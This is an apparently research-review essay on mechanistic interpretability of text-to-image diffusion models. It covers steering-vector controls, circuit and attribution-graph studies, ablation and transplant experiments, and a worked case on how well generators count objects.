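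Activation patching, which Huang and Chang compared with their probes, involves no learning. The tester would copy all of one layer's activations from "a red cube" into the run for the sphere. This may transfer the cube as well as the colour, but it gives a reference point. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared learned interventions in language models with a copy of the whole state at the same place. In one example, a single learned direction changed the output three times as much as the whole copy did. They traced most of this excess to the training objective, which rewarded ever larger effects. If a learned vector works much better than a copy in an image generator, the optimiser may likewise be the reason.

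A second control limits how many numbers the optimiser can choose when it builds the vector. Limiting the vector's length is not enough, since Trabucco and colleagues found working solutions very close to unrelated words. A tester could let the optimiser adjust the strength of one direction taken from the model's own embeddings, then two directions, then ten, and record the success rate each time. If one or two are enough to produce a red sphere, most of the picture must come from the model, but if the sphere appears only with thousands of adjustable numbers, the vector may be supplying much of it.

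Vector length can still indicate reachability in some layers. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that longer vectors went with lower reachability at the bottleneck, but found no such pattern for the text embedding. The final error of the optimisation was a poor guide to reachability at the bottleneck.

Random targets provide a third control. The tester makes pictures that the model can't have learned to draw, such as spheres covered in one fixed, random pattern of coloured squares, and fits a vector of the same size with the same number of steps. By analogy with Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, the useful figure is

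steering selectivity = reachability of the real target − reachability of the random target

If steering produces red spheres 60% of the time and the random pattern 5% of the time, the vector probably relies on something the model learned. If the rates are 60% and 55%, the result is inconclusive. The random target should be about as detailed as the real one, because otherwise it may fail simply because it is harder to draw. The tester should also try a random vector of the same length, in case any large disturbance changes the spheres' colour.

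The last control is a model that never learned the concept. A developer can train two models in the same way, except that one never sees anything red, and fit vectors for both to the same pictures of red spheres. If the model that never saw red draws red spheres as often as the other, the vector must be supplying the colour. The result with the square in front needs a similar control. Those models had seen squares in the back, so a model that had never seen a square would show how much of the 50% the vector could achieve alone. An untrained network is a weaker control because it can't draw anything well enough to score.

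The early checkpoints of Park and colleagues come close to such a control, because the same interventions failed on the same architecture before it had learned to vary size and colour independently. Outsiders can't retrain a large generator or get its early checkpoints, so for Stable Diffusion they would have to rely on the other three controls.

### What a result implies

The four explanations predict different results for a vector fitted to red spheres and one learned from other red shapes:

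| Explanation | Vector fitted to red spheres | Vector learned from other red shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Absent capability (no spheres) | fails, unless the vector supplies the sphere | fails |
| Unreachable capability | succeeds | succeeds |
| Interference | succeeds if strong enough | succeeds if strong enough |
| Fragmented procedures | usually fails, but may succeed by an unusual route | fails |

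Success in the first column, with the controls in place, shows that the weights can produce a red sphere, but not that the model has one procedure for red. An optimiser might get the colour by combining parts that the model never uses together, or by finding a separate procedure that happens to work for spheres.

Success in the second column is better evidence for a shared procedure. If the model has never seen a red sphere, success also shows that the layers after the change can combine a familiar colour with a familiar shape, which is a form of compositional generalisation. A user who types "a red sphere" still won't get one, though. The vector may also have bypassed the fragmented part of the network. If a separate component for each shape turns the word "red" into a colour signal, but later layers use the same signal for every shape, a vector added to those later layers will work for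 every shape. The tester should therefore try several layers and report where the vector starts to work.

A tester can distinguish interference from an unreachable capability by weakening the competing colour instead of adding red. Suppose the model knows red, blue, green and yellow, and spheres were usually blue in training. The tester prompts for "a red sphere" and subtracts only the blue direction. If interference was the problem, the sphere should come out red, because the prompt had already triggered red. If the prompt never triggered red, the sphere should come out in some other colour, or in different colours with different seeds. Park and colleagues' formula strengthens one feature and weakens another at the same time, so a tester would have to try each change separately. The test needs more than two colours, because if the model knows only red and blue, removing blue might give red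 under either explanation.

A failed vector is harder to interpret than a successful one because it may be in the wrong layer, too weak, or straight where the concept follows a curve. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) separates two kinds of failure in language models. If a concept isn't represented in the activations, no steering method can work. If it is represented in a nonlinear way, the usual vector (the average activation with the concept minus the average without it) fails, but a nonlinear method might succeed. For 24 families of concepts, a measure of how well the concept lined up with the model's output predicted the strength of steering, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. That measure may not work for image generators, but a probe can help in a similar way. If a nonlinear probe detects red and a linear one doesn't, the failure of a straight vector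 is weak evidence that the capability is missing.

Failure in the second column points to fragmentation only if the vector works on new pictures of the shapes it came from, and on at least one other shape that the optimiser didn't use. Otherwise the vector may just be bad. The model must also be able to draw spheres in other colours.

Some combinations may be out of reach for every method of this kind. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, studied models that combine the predictions for several familiar conditions to produce a new one. For two changes to a common starting point, the rule is

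combined prediction = prediction with change 1 + prediction with change 2 − prediction with neither

Even when this rule is correct for finished pictures, it is usually wrong for the noisy ones in between, though better sampling methods can reduce that error. In many of the researchers' experiments, the model's inaccurate predictions were a larger problem. Typical examples of the new combination looked unlike anything in the training data for either change, so the network had never learned to remove noise from them. The researchers conjecture that in certain cases no technique applied after training can produce the combination efficiently, at least in a standard diffusion model. The small blue circles show that this isn't true of every missing combination. Where it is true, steering would keep failing even if the model drew each part well on its own, and the developer would have to change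 the training.

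## Comparing the mechanisms in two contexts

If a steering vector turns a sphere red, the layers after it can colour a sphere. The model may still use one set of components for red cubes and another for red cylinders. To find out, a researcher has to compare the components, because two networks can draw the same picture in different ways.

Suppose a network draws a face with two eyes. Let x be the horizontal position, with 0 in the middle, and let bump(z) be 1 if z is within 0.1 of zero and 0 otherwise. Two formulas put the eyes in the same places:

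shared: brightness = bump(|x| − 0.4)

separate: brightness = bump(x − 0.4) + bump(x + 0.4)

Nobody could tell the two formulas apart by looking at the picture. But if you change a single 0.4 to 0.5, the first formula moves both eyes outwards and the second moves only one. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) makes a similar point about causal models in general. Different internal mechanisms can give the same result for every intervention on the variables we observe. For an image generator, those variables are the prompts and the pictures. To distinguish such mechanisms, we have to change something inside the network.

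### The bred skull and the trained skull

Kumar and colleagues compared the mechanisms in two small networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes the position of one pixel (its two coordinates and its distance from the centre) and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. Because position is the only input, each network can draw only one picture.

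The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, and the visitor picked one or more as parents. An algorithm then made the next generation by changing connection weights and occasionally adding neurons. Visitors could also continue breeding from pictures others had published. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull.

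The researchers made the second network by keeping the first one's layout, replacing all the weights with random values and training it by gradient descent to copy the skull. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' pictures looked identical.

Because these networks have so few inputs, a single image can show everything a neuron does. The researchers recorded each neuron's activation at every pixel and colored low values red and high values blue. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the whole network uses only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network's neurons show a patchwork of fine detail, much of it nothing like a skull. Its left and right sides seem to match only in the final output, not in any of the 12 internal layers.

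The researchers then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture, which they call a weight sweep. In the bred network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens. Another makes the skull wink, which breaks the symmetry but leaves the rest of the face intact. Sweeps of the trained network distort the skull and almost always ruin its symmetry. The researchers chose the published examples to show both networks at their best, and the full set is available with the code.

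The same contrast appears in two other Picbreeder images, an apple and a butterfly. In the bred apple, varying one weight swings the stem from side to side without changing the fruit, whereas in the trained apple, a sweep that changes the size of the fruit also changes the stem. The trained butterfly network draws the left and right wings separately.

The bred skull clearly resembles the first formula for the eyes. The trained skull is harder to classify. In the sweeps, its two halves don't vary together, but a network with one disorderly procedure for the whole face could also produce this. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the network has a separate procedure for each half. If so, disabling the neurons that draw the left half should leave the right half intact, but they don't report testing this.

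### Objections to the skull comparison

One objection is that looking at single neurons may mislead. Suppose one neuron contains a symmetrical face plus static, and another contains the same face minus that static. Neither looks symmetrical, but their average is a clean face. Similarly, the network might be well organised in a different basis, meaning a different set of directions in the space of activations.

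In reply, Kumar and colleagues first used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. This made the trained skull look slightly more orderly, but still far less orderly than the bred one. They then swept weights along random directions, so that the result didn't depend on the choice of basis. The bred skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained one still fell apart.

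The second reply is strong evidence that the trained network is less orderly in any basis, but it doesn't rule out a shared face hidden under static. If the static normally cancels out, a random change to the weights would upset the balance and spoil the picture even if the face is shared. This is plausible because when the researchers trained networks with a more common type of neuron, they saw skull shapes overlaid with erratic fine patterns that cancelled out by the end. That result looks at least as much like entanglement as like separate procedures.

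Another objection is that a network that draws one picture is too simple to tell us much about a generator that draws millions. Kumar and colleagues answer that the whole skull stands for everything a larger model can do, not for a single generated picture, because each pixel is an input with its own correct output. This is a reasonable defence of the analogy, but it isn't evidence about large models. The butterfly and the apple make it less likely that the skull is a fluke, but they are single pictures too. The researchers suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then many more, and say that at some point it might start to share its procedures.

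The networks are also unusual because their neurons use functions such as sines and Gaussians, and a single neuron that computes a Gaussian of x is automatically symmetrical. The bred network's wiring was irregular too, and gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to train a network with that wiring. The researchers therefore converted the bred network to a standard layout with full connections between neighbouring layers, which performs exactly the same computation, and trained the second network in that layout.

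The conversion guarantees that the orderly solution was available to gradient descent, which didn't find it. Networks with ReLUs, the more common neurons, were disorderly too, so the unusual activation functions don't explain the disorder. But evolution could choose the wiring as it went along, whereas gradient descent had to work with fixed wiring. The comparison therefore shows that training can produce a disorderly network even when an orderly one exists, but not which difference between the two methods is responsible.

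### Two circuits for "above"

A full text-to-image model has too many possible prompts for anyone to display everything a neuron does. Researchers instead look for a circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out one function.

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small text-to-image models on 10,000 pictures of two shapes, with captions such as "red triangle is above blue circle". The models had to learn eight spatial relations, and they differed in size and text encoder. One encoder gave each word a fixed random vector plus a signal for its position in the sentence. Another was T5, a pretrained language model that adjusts each word's vector based on the rest of the sentence.

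With random vectors, the largest model draws the scene in two stages. Both involve attention heads, the units in a cross-attention layer that pass information from words to image regions.

1. A head in one layer reads the relation word. For "above", it produces a gradient that is strongest at the top of the canvas, and it marks the places where the first object should go. It is active from the first denoising step, before the image contains anything.
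2. A head in a later layer reads the shape word and draws the shape in the marked region. It is most active a few steps later.

The model has 144 such heads, but these two matter far more than the rest. When the researchers disabled the first head's connection to the relation word, accuracy on relations fell from 67% to 33%. Disabling the second head's connection to the shape word reduced accuracy on shapes from 90% to 76%. Doing the same to other heads had almost no effect. Feeding the first head's output directly to the second was enough to make the second attend to the word "square" from the marked region.

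The second head connects each shape to its word regardless of the relation or which object comes first in the sentence, as we would expect of a shared procedure. But the evidence for this is an attention pattern, and the drop in shape accuracy from disabling the head is a single overall figure, so we can't tell whether accuracy falls equally for squares and circles.

The T5 model solves the same task differently. Hiding the relation word from the image has little effect, because T5 has already mixed that word's meaning into the other words. Hiding the second shape word lowers accuracy by about 50% on shapes, on relations and on matching colours to shapes. To confirm that this word carries the relation, the researchers took its vector in a prompt about a circle to the lower left of a square, subtracted the direction for "lower left" and added three times the direction for "lower right". The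 circle moved to the lower right, and the shapes and colours stayed the same.

The two models do about equally well on captions in the training format but not on slightly different ones. The table gives accuracy on relations for the largest models, including one with CLIP as its text encoder:

| Wording | Random vectors | T5 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "square is above circle" | 84% | 81% | 76% |
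| "square is above the circle" | 86% | 50% | 78% |
| "square above the circle" | 84% | 40% | 77% |
| "the square is above the circle" | 83% | 53% | 79% |

Adding "the" changes T5's vector for the second shape, and the change happens to point partly along the direction for "lower left". As a result, the first object ended up an average of 34 pixels too far left relative to the second, in a picture 128 pixels wide. The T5 model still drew the right shapes in the right colours.

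Wang and colleagues attribute this weakness to reading the relation and the object from the same word. I doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the smaller CLIP model they dissected also gets the relation mainly from the second shape word, yet it handled the extra words well. The training captions also never had "the" directly before a shape, so large generators, which are trained on much more varied captions, probably don't have this problem.

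The T5 model handles a relation in one sentence but not in a nearly identical one. The same attention head responds to both sentences but receives a distorted signal in the second, so this is an unreachable capability, and a better encoding of the prompt should fix it. Judging from the outputs alone, one could easily mistake the failure for fragmentation.

The researchers also tried their methods on PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained generator. Only 8 of 30 pairs of objects gave more than trivial accuracy, so they had few successes to explain. They found three attention heads that seem relevant to spatial relations, and for one prompt about a dog and a human, most of the spatial information was in the relation word.

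### Tracing a colour through FLUX.1

*DifFRACT* follows individual features through FLUX.1 [schnell], a large open model that makes a picture in four denoising steps. Its first 19 blocks process text and image in two separate streams, which exchange information through attention. The method works like this:

1. **Build readable substitutes.** Each stream in a block contains an MLP, a small network that processes every position separately. The researchers train a transcoder to predict the MLP's output from its input, using a dictionary of 49,152 features. A penalty keeps most of them at zero, so each prediction depends on relatively few features, and many of these correspond to something recognisable, such as red regions.
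2. **Choose a target.** This is one feature at one position and one denoising step, such as the red feature on a stop sign.
3. **Make the computation additive.** The researchers substitute the transcoders for the MLPs, add back their errors, and freeze the attention patterns at the values they had for this picture. The signal that reaches the target is then a plain sum:

   signal = constant + contributions of earlier features + contributions of errors and inputs

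A feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target, and it can be negative.
4. **Draw an attribution graph.** The program works backwards from the target and expands the most influential features first, up to 1,000 times. This takes about 40 minutes on one high-end processor. The program then merges copies of the same feature at different positions.
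5. **Prune it.** The program keeps the features that account for 80% of the influence on the target, and then the connections that account for 98% of what remains.
6. **Intervene.** The researchers multiply chosen activations by a number α and generate the picture again. Setting α to 0 would switch a feature off, and a negative α reverses its effect.

They used this to study why FLUX.1 often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. In the graph, features that associate stop signs with red raise the signal to the red feature more than features for "white" lower it. This lets them observe the interference inside the network instead of inferring it from the picture.

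They then tried to correct the colour with α at −80. They tested eight prompts, including a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate, with 30 seeds each. One person labelled the pictures without knowing which intervention had produced them.

| Features changed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
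| Red, plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Red, plus the three that stand out most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Red, plus the three most often active together with it | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Red, plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph gave the best result, but its lead of 5.4 points over the features often active together with red isn't statistically significant. It also destroyed fewer objects, though the gap shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 when a vision-language model relabelled the pictures. Most of the graph's damage came from one prompt, where it destroyed all 30 blue strawberries, compared with about 3 objects in the other 210 pictures.

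The researchers repeated the test on two other models, with the vision-language model as the only judge. When the original picture showed the usual colour, the features from the graph corrected it 81.9% of the time on FLUX.1 [dev] and 65.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The features often active together with red corrected it 62.7% and 41.4% of the time, respectively.

These results suggest that FLUX.1 has a shared procedure for red, but they don't establish it. The red feature responds to red regions on any object, and the same four features corrected 26 to 30 of the 30 pictures for each of the first three prompts. However, setting α to −80 goes beyond switching a feature off and pushes the image strongly away from red, which could remove the colour from an object even if different components had put it there. Setting α to 0 would better test whether stop signs and ladybugs depend on the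 same feature.

FLUX.1 also draws round wheels when asked for a bicycle with square ones. The text features for roundness are already weak for this prompt, and suppressing them further had no effect, though it should have helped if they were overriding a working procedure for square wheels. Amplifying features for angular shapes in the image stream only added square outlines around wheels that stayed round. Perhaps the model can't apply squareness to a wheel, but the roundness could also come from components that the researchers didn't change.

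They would have been easy to miss, because the graphs cover only the first 16 of FLUX.1's 57 blocks. For a target in the image stream, the features in a pruned graph account for 46% of the signal and the error terms for another 30%. Freezing the attention patterns means that a graph can show where information flows but not why the model attends there. The researchers also found their examples by inspecting about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so these aren't a random sample of how FLUX.1 works. (Their examples include features for number words, which matter for counting.)

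A graph also explains only one target in one picture. Testing for fragmentation would require finding the components behind the same concept in two contexts and checking whether the two sets are interchangeable.

### Disabling the components

The most direct test is to find the components that produce the concept in one context, disable them and see what happens in the other. For red cubes and red cylinders:

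1. Generate "a red cube" and "a blue cube" from the same starting noise, and rank the model's components by how much each contributes to the difference. Use many pairs of prompts with different backgrounds.
2. Disable the top components in new pictures of red cubes. It is better to give them the values they had in the matching blue picture than to set them to zero, which may push the network into a state it never normally reaches.
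3. Disable the same components in pictures of red cylinders.
4. Repeat the procedure with components found from cylinders, because cylinders may use everything that cubes use and something extra as well.
5. Disable the same number of random components for comparison.

With invented numbers, the share of pictures with the right shape in red might be:

| Condition | Red cubes | Red cylinders |
|---|---|---|
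| Nothing disabled | 95% | 95% |
| Cube components disabled, shared procedure | 10% | 14% |
| Cube components disabled, separate procedures | 10% | 92% |

A useful summary is the ratio of the two drops:

transfer = drop in the other context ÷ drop in the original context

This gives 81/85 ≈ 0.95 for the shared procedure and 3/85 ≈ 0.04 for separate ones. Real models may well fall between these values, for example if cubes and cylinders share the last stage of colouring but not the first. The tester should then disable the components layer by layer to find where the two procedures begin to share components.

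A high ratio can be misleading if some of the components are used for many attributes besides colour. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, found that MLPs in the earliest blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium ranked highly for every attribute they compared. Disabling those MLPs would make the model worse at drawing red cylinders even if it coloured cubes and cylinders separately. The tester should therefore leave out components that matter as much for size or background as for colour, and check that the images still show well-formed cylinders.

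A network may also have backup components. If disabling the cube components hardly reduces the number of red cubes, other components have taken over, and the result for cylinders means little.

A high ratio would make compositional generalisation more likely, since a procedure that works for cubes and cylinders may also work for spheres. But it wouldn't guarantee generalisation, because two shapes could share a procedure that a third doesn't use.

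### Transplanting them

Disabling components can't tell us much about the man and the ape, because the generator fails to draw the ape correctly even with every component working. A tester could look for a prompt that does produce an ape with an extra thumb, or compare the man with another subject that the generator can draw with one, such as a marble statue. Alternatively, the tester could copy the components' activations from the run that draws the man into the run that draws the ape.

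This is the activation patching that Huang and Chang used on their counting network. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), a study of language models, averages the activations over many prompts before copying them, so that less of any single prompt comes along. It also measures the effect across several input formats, which play much the same role as contexts do here. For an image generator, the corresponding measure is

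transplant effect = reachability with the transplant − reachability without it

The main difficulty is copying the thumb without copying the man's other features. In one example from *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026), FLUX.2 Klein received a photograph of a parking garage and the instruction to add a traffic cone. Transplanting the text activations from that run into a run without the photograph produced a picture with both the cone and the garage. A careless transplant from a man to an ape might likewise give the ape a human hand.

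To reduce this problem, the tester could record the chosen components' activations for men with an extra thumb and for men with normal hands, average the difference over many pairs, and add only that difference to the ape's activations. Activations in the image stream are also tied to positions, so the thumb could end up in the background unless the two hands are in the same place. Components that act on the text may therefore be easier to transplant.

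If the transplant works on women, children and other men but not on apes, that is good evidence for fragmented procedures. The tester should also transplant something else onto the ape's hand, such as a ring, to check that transplants work on apes at all. If the ape gets a proper extra thumb, the components that draw one on men can also draw one on apes, and the fault is probably in how the prompt triggers them or in a competing association.

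### Has anyone tried it on a man and an ape?

No published study seems to have disabled or transplanted the components for one concept across two contexts like these. OpenAI hasn't released the weights of the generator in the thumb test, so outsiders couldn't run this experiment on it. But several studies of open models have done parts of the experiment.

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) looked for the parts of a generator that cause particular objects, styles, colours and actions. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) removed the components that contribute to one kind of object in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked the effect on other kinds. Removing the components for chain saws reduced the share of chain saw pictures that a classifier recognised from 69% to 0%, and the share for other objects from 79.2% to 69.2%. The second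 drop suggests that the concepts are entangled or that some of the removed components are general-purpose. It doesn't measure fragmentation, which would require removing the components that produce chain saws in a forest, for example, and then prompting for a chain saw in a kitchen.

Butt and colleagues removed a single FLUX.1 block's contribution to the image and found that this block adds the concept. They studied several concepts, including facial expressions and seasons. But a block is a large part of the network and could easily contain two separate procedures. The block they tested also comes after the ones that *DifFRACT*'s graphs cover, so those graphs may miss an important stage.

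The closest study is by Yamamoto and colleagues. They trained a language model to answer questions about Stable Diffusion's activations, such as what colour a door will be. They then generated pictures from pairs of prompts like "red door" and "blue door", using the same starting noise for both, and ranked 1,375 components by how much each moved the answer from one colour to the other. Finally, they regenerated one picture of a pair, replacing the top components' outputs with those from the other, and used another model to check whether the attribute had changed too.

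| Components swapped | Highest-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56.2% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 65.0% | 8.7% |
| 16 | 81.2% | 8.7% |
| 32 | 86.3% | 12.5% |

These success rates are averages over five attributes: rendering style, colour saturation, main subject, wetness and door colour. No human checked the judge's answers, but the gap between the ranked and random components is too large to dismiss, so the highest-ranked components do help determine the attribute.

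Every pair used for door colour shows a door, so these pairs can't show whether the same components also colour cars or the model has a separate set for them. Researchers could test this with existing tools by ranking the components on doors, then swapping them between pictures of a red car and a blue car.

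## Counting as a worked case

Number is a convenient concept for trying out the whole sequence of tests, because a number word fits in front of almost any noun and image generators often draw the wrong number of objects. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (Guo, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 generators on prompts for one to fifteen objects, and none got the number right on even half of the prompts.

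### People, plants and fruit

A typical prompt was "Generate 13 chairs on a wooden floor in a watercolor style". Each generator drew four pictures per prompt, and a prompt counted as solved if at least one of the four had the right number of objects. That rule is generous, since a generator that gets a quarter of its pictures right would solve 68% of the prompts. Even so, almost every generator solved fewer than 10% of the prompts for eleven to fifteen objects, but roughly 60% to 80% of those for one to five.

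Guo and colleagues call the variation between kinds of object minimal, but it looks substantial. These are the shares of prompts solved by five of the generators, with the average for all 15:

| Generator | Humans | Animals | Furniture | Shapes | Fruit | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
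| Kling | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Imagen 3 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Average of 15 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Grok 3's gap between humans and plants is far too large to be chance, given 525 prompts per generator. Plants may be hard to count, because it isn't always clear where one ends and the next begins. The five people who checked the pictures agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.58. But the difficulty of counting plants can't explain why Gemini did best on shapes and Kling did worst on them.

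If a generator used one procedure to set the number of any kind of object, its accuracy should fall in much the same way for every kind as the number rises, after allowing for how well it draws each one. Separate procedures could produce patterns like Grok 3's, but so could uneven drawing skill. We need a control like the ape's normal hand, which here would be the accuracy for a single plant or person. The published results by category don't provide it because they combine all fifteen numbers.

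The researchers also tried to improve counting by breaking up the request, as in "3 times 4 watermelons". Average accuracy fell from 42% to 26% with multiplication, 23% with addition, 34% with a grid and 20% with positional instructions. If the generators have a hidden ability to count, these prompts don't bring it out. But four templates are a very small prompt search, and most of them replace one number with several, which probably makes the request harder.

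### Following a number without hitting it

A generator that draws 11 cribs for "twelve" and 17 for "twenty" is using the number, if only loosely. Another might draw 9 cribs both times. Exact-match accuracy is zero for both, although the first has some ability to control number and the second may have none. Yue and Vance set out to separate these cases in *Same Layout, Different Count*, which covers five open models. Their method is a strict form of paired prompts:

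1. Choose a type of object and a seed, so that the starting noise is the same for every request.
2. Generate "a photo of twelve cribs", "a photo of twenty cribs" and so on, changing nothing except the number.
3. Have two people count the objects in each picture without seeing the prompt. If they disagree, a third person counts too, and the median is final. People counted 3,088 pictures this way.
4. Compare the counts for every pair of requests.

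If n(c) is the count for a request of c objects, and c′ is a larger request from the same noise, then

order = Pr[ n(c′) > n(c), given that n(c′) ≠ n(c) ]

The order is the share of pairs in which the larger request produces more objects, excluding ties. It is 1 if the larger request always produces more, and 0.5 if raising the requested number doesn't consistently raise or lower the count. Suppose requests for 12, 20 and 25 cribs produce 10, 14 and 13. Every count is wrong, but the larger request produces more cribs in two of the three pairs, so the order is 0.67. Always drawing too many cribs doesn't lower a model's order, because both pictures in a pair have the same object and the same noise.

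To decide what a good score would be, Yue and Vance simulated a loose estimator:

count = request × e^(s × z), rounded to a whole number

Here z is a standard normal random number and s sets the scatter. With s at 0.30, about two thirds of the counts for "twenty" fall between 15 and 27. The researchers used values of s from 0.30 to 0.45 and added realistic mistakes by the people counting. The real models' results come from 16 types of object with one seed each:

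| Model | Order, 2 to 8 objects | Order, 12 to 25 | Exact, 12 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0% |
| SD3.5-M (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 4% |
| SDXL | 0.89 | 0.65 | 3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.89 | 0.73 | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.99 | 0.78 | 21% |
| Loose estimator | 0.85 to 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.80 | 5% to 7% |

All five models follow the requested number when it is small. Between 12 and 25, FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image still follow it about as well as the looser estimator, but SD3.5-M and FLUX.1-dev don't. Exact-match accuracy would barely show this difference, since SD3.5-M scores 4% and the estimator 5% to 7%. Relative error isn't much better, since a model that drew sixteen objects for every request from 12 to 30 would be off by 27% on average, less than the looser estimator's 38%.

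With only 16 types of object, the intervals are wide, from 0.43 to 0.69 for SD3.5-M and from 0.65 to 0.90 for Qwen-Image. Comparisons on the same objects separate the two better models from the two worse ones but leave SDXL's place unclear. A larger test of SD3.5-M used 64 types of object, two seeds and an automatic detector (SAM 3) to count the objects. The model's order for requests from 12 to 30 was 0.50, and the data rule out anything above about 0.54.

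Even the better models don't treat large numbers as points on a smooth scale. FLUX.2 [klein]'s median count rose to 20 for "twenty-five" and then dropped to 9 for "thirty". Qwen-Image drew the exact number of objects in 63% of pictures when the prompt asked for twelve, but in only 6% when it asked for twenty-five. Of its 17 pictures with exact counts above ten, 10 were complete grids, with the same number of objects in every row. A model could draw these from a few familiar grids, without a general procedure for setting the number of objects.

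### The number as a disturbance

In SD3.5-M, a different large number does change the picture. The table compares this change with four others, using the detector's counts. The change in count is the average difference in log(1 + n), where 0.5 means the count changes by a factor of about 1.6. The layout score is the correlation between small greyscale versions of the two pictures.

| What changes | Layout kept, 12 to 30 | Change in count, 2 to 8 | Change in count, 12 to 30 |
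|---|---|---|---|
| The number | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| The seed | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| "Twelve" becomes "12", etc. | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| "Photo" becomes "photograph" | not given | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Only the fine detail of the noise | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

When a prompt asks for a small number of objects, that number affects how many the generator draws more than anything else in the table does. For large numbers, changing "twelve" to "twenty" changes the count about as much as changing "twelve" to "12", and the direction is just as unpredictable.

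The last row comes from an experiment that keeps the coarse pattern of the starting noise and replaces everything finer than an eighth of the image. This preserves the layout about as well as changing the number does, but the count still moves about two thirds as far. In SD3.5-M, then, the coarse noise largely determines where things go in a crowded picture, but not how many there are.

The effect of requesting a large number also depends on the object. Yue and Vance measured how much each source contributed to the variation in SD3.5-M's counts when 12 to 30 objects were requested. The type of object accounted for 66%, the noise for 8% and the requested number for 0.2%. Particular combinations of object and number accounted for another 4.4%, and the rest was unexplained. About a sixth of the variation in the count when the requested number changed was repeated with a second seed. This repeated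 change was an increase in the count for some objects and a decrease for others.

We would expect roughly this if the model had learned something different about "twenty-five" for each kind of object. But the estimate for combinations is uncertain (0.9% to 8.2%), and part of it could come from a detector that misses certain objects when they are small.

SDXL shows a bigger difference between object lists. On the ordinary list, which includes wardrobes and hammocks, its order between 12 and 25 was 0.65. On a list of objects chosen so that the detector could detect them, such as softballs and thimbles, it was 0.78, and the median count rose from 13.5 for "twelve" to 43.5 for "thirty". SDXL may count some objects with a procedure that doesn't extend to others. Thirty separate thimbles may also just be easier to draw than thirty separate wardrobes.

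### Where the number goes in SD3.5-M

SD3.5-M's failure to count past ten could begin in the text encoders. To check, the researchers trained a linear probe on encodings of prompts, leaving out one number word, then tested it on prompts with that word. For prompts about the same object, the probe put large numbers in the right order 89% of the time and small numbers 98%. The encoding therefore contains the size of the number, though that doesn't mean the denoiser uses it.

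The denoiser's predictions suggest that it mostly doesn't distinguish larger numbers by value. Changing "two" to "four" altered the early predictions 2.8 times as much as changing "two" to "2". For "twelve" and "twenty-five", the corresponding ratio was only 1.34, so most of the effect could come from the change in wording rather than the change in number.

The number doesn't take effect too late either. The researchers changed the number for five of the 40 denoising steps, then restored it. Switching between small numbers moved the count in the right direction during the first ten steps and had little effect afterwards. Switching between "twelve" and "twenty-five" in the first five steps changed the count for 64% of the objects, but only 46% of those changes were in the right direction. Writing the original number in digits during those steps changed the count for almost as many objects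 (59%).

Yue and Vance then tried to steer the model by magnifying the difference between its predictions for the two numbers during the first ten steps, much as guidance magnifies the effect of a whole prompt. Small numbers kept their order, but the order score for twelve and twenty-five fell from 0.52 without steering to 0.41 with the strongest steering.

They also took the difference between "four" and "two" as a direction and added it to a request for twelve. The median count fell from 8 to 4, whereas it should have risen if the direction meant "more". The direction seems to lead towards pictures of about four objects, so it isn't a general control for quantity.

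Finally, they trained a LoRA, a small set of adjustments to the model's weights, on 1,653 pictures of 12 to 30 objects and 384 of two to four. The model had generated all the pictures, and their captions were correct. They tested the LoRA on 64 types of object that were not in the training pictures. For comparison, they trained a second LoRA on the same pictures but shuffled the large numbers among the captions.

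| Exact counts, by detector | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44% | 16% | 12% | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| Correct captions | 70% | 53% | 36% | 41% | 2% | 12% |
| Shuffled captions | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

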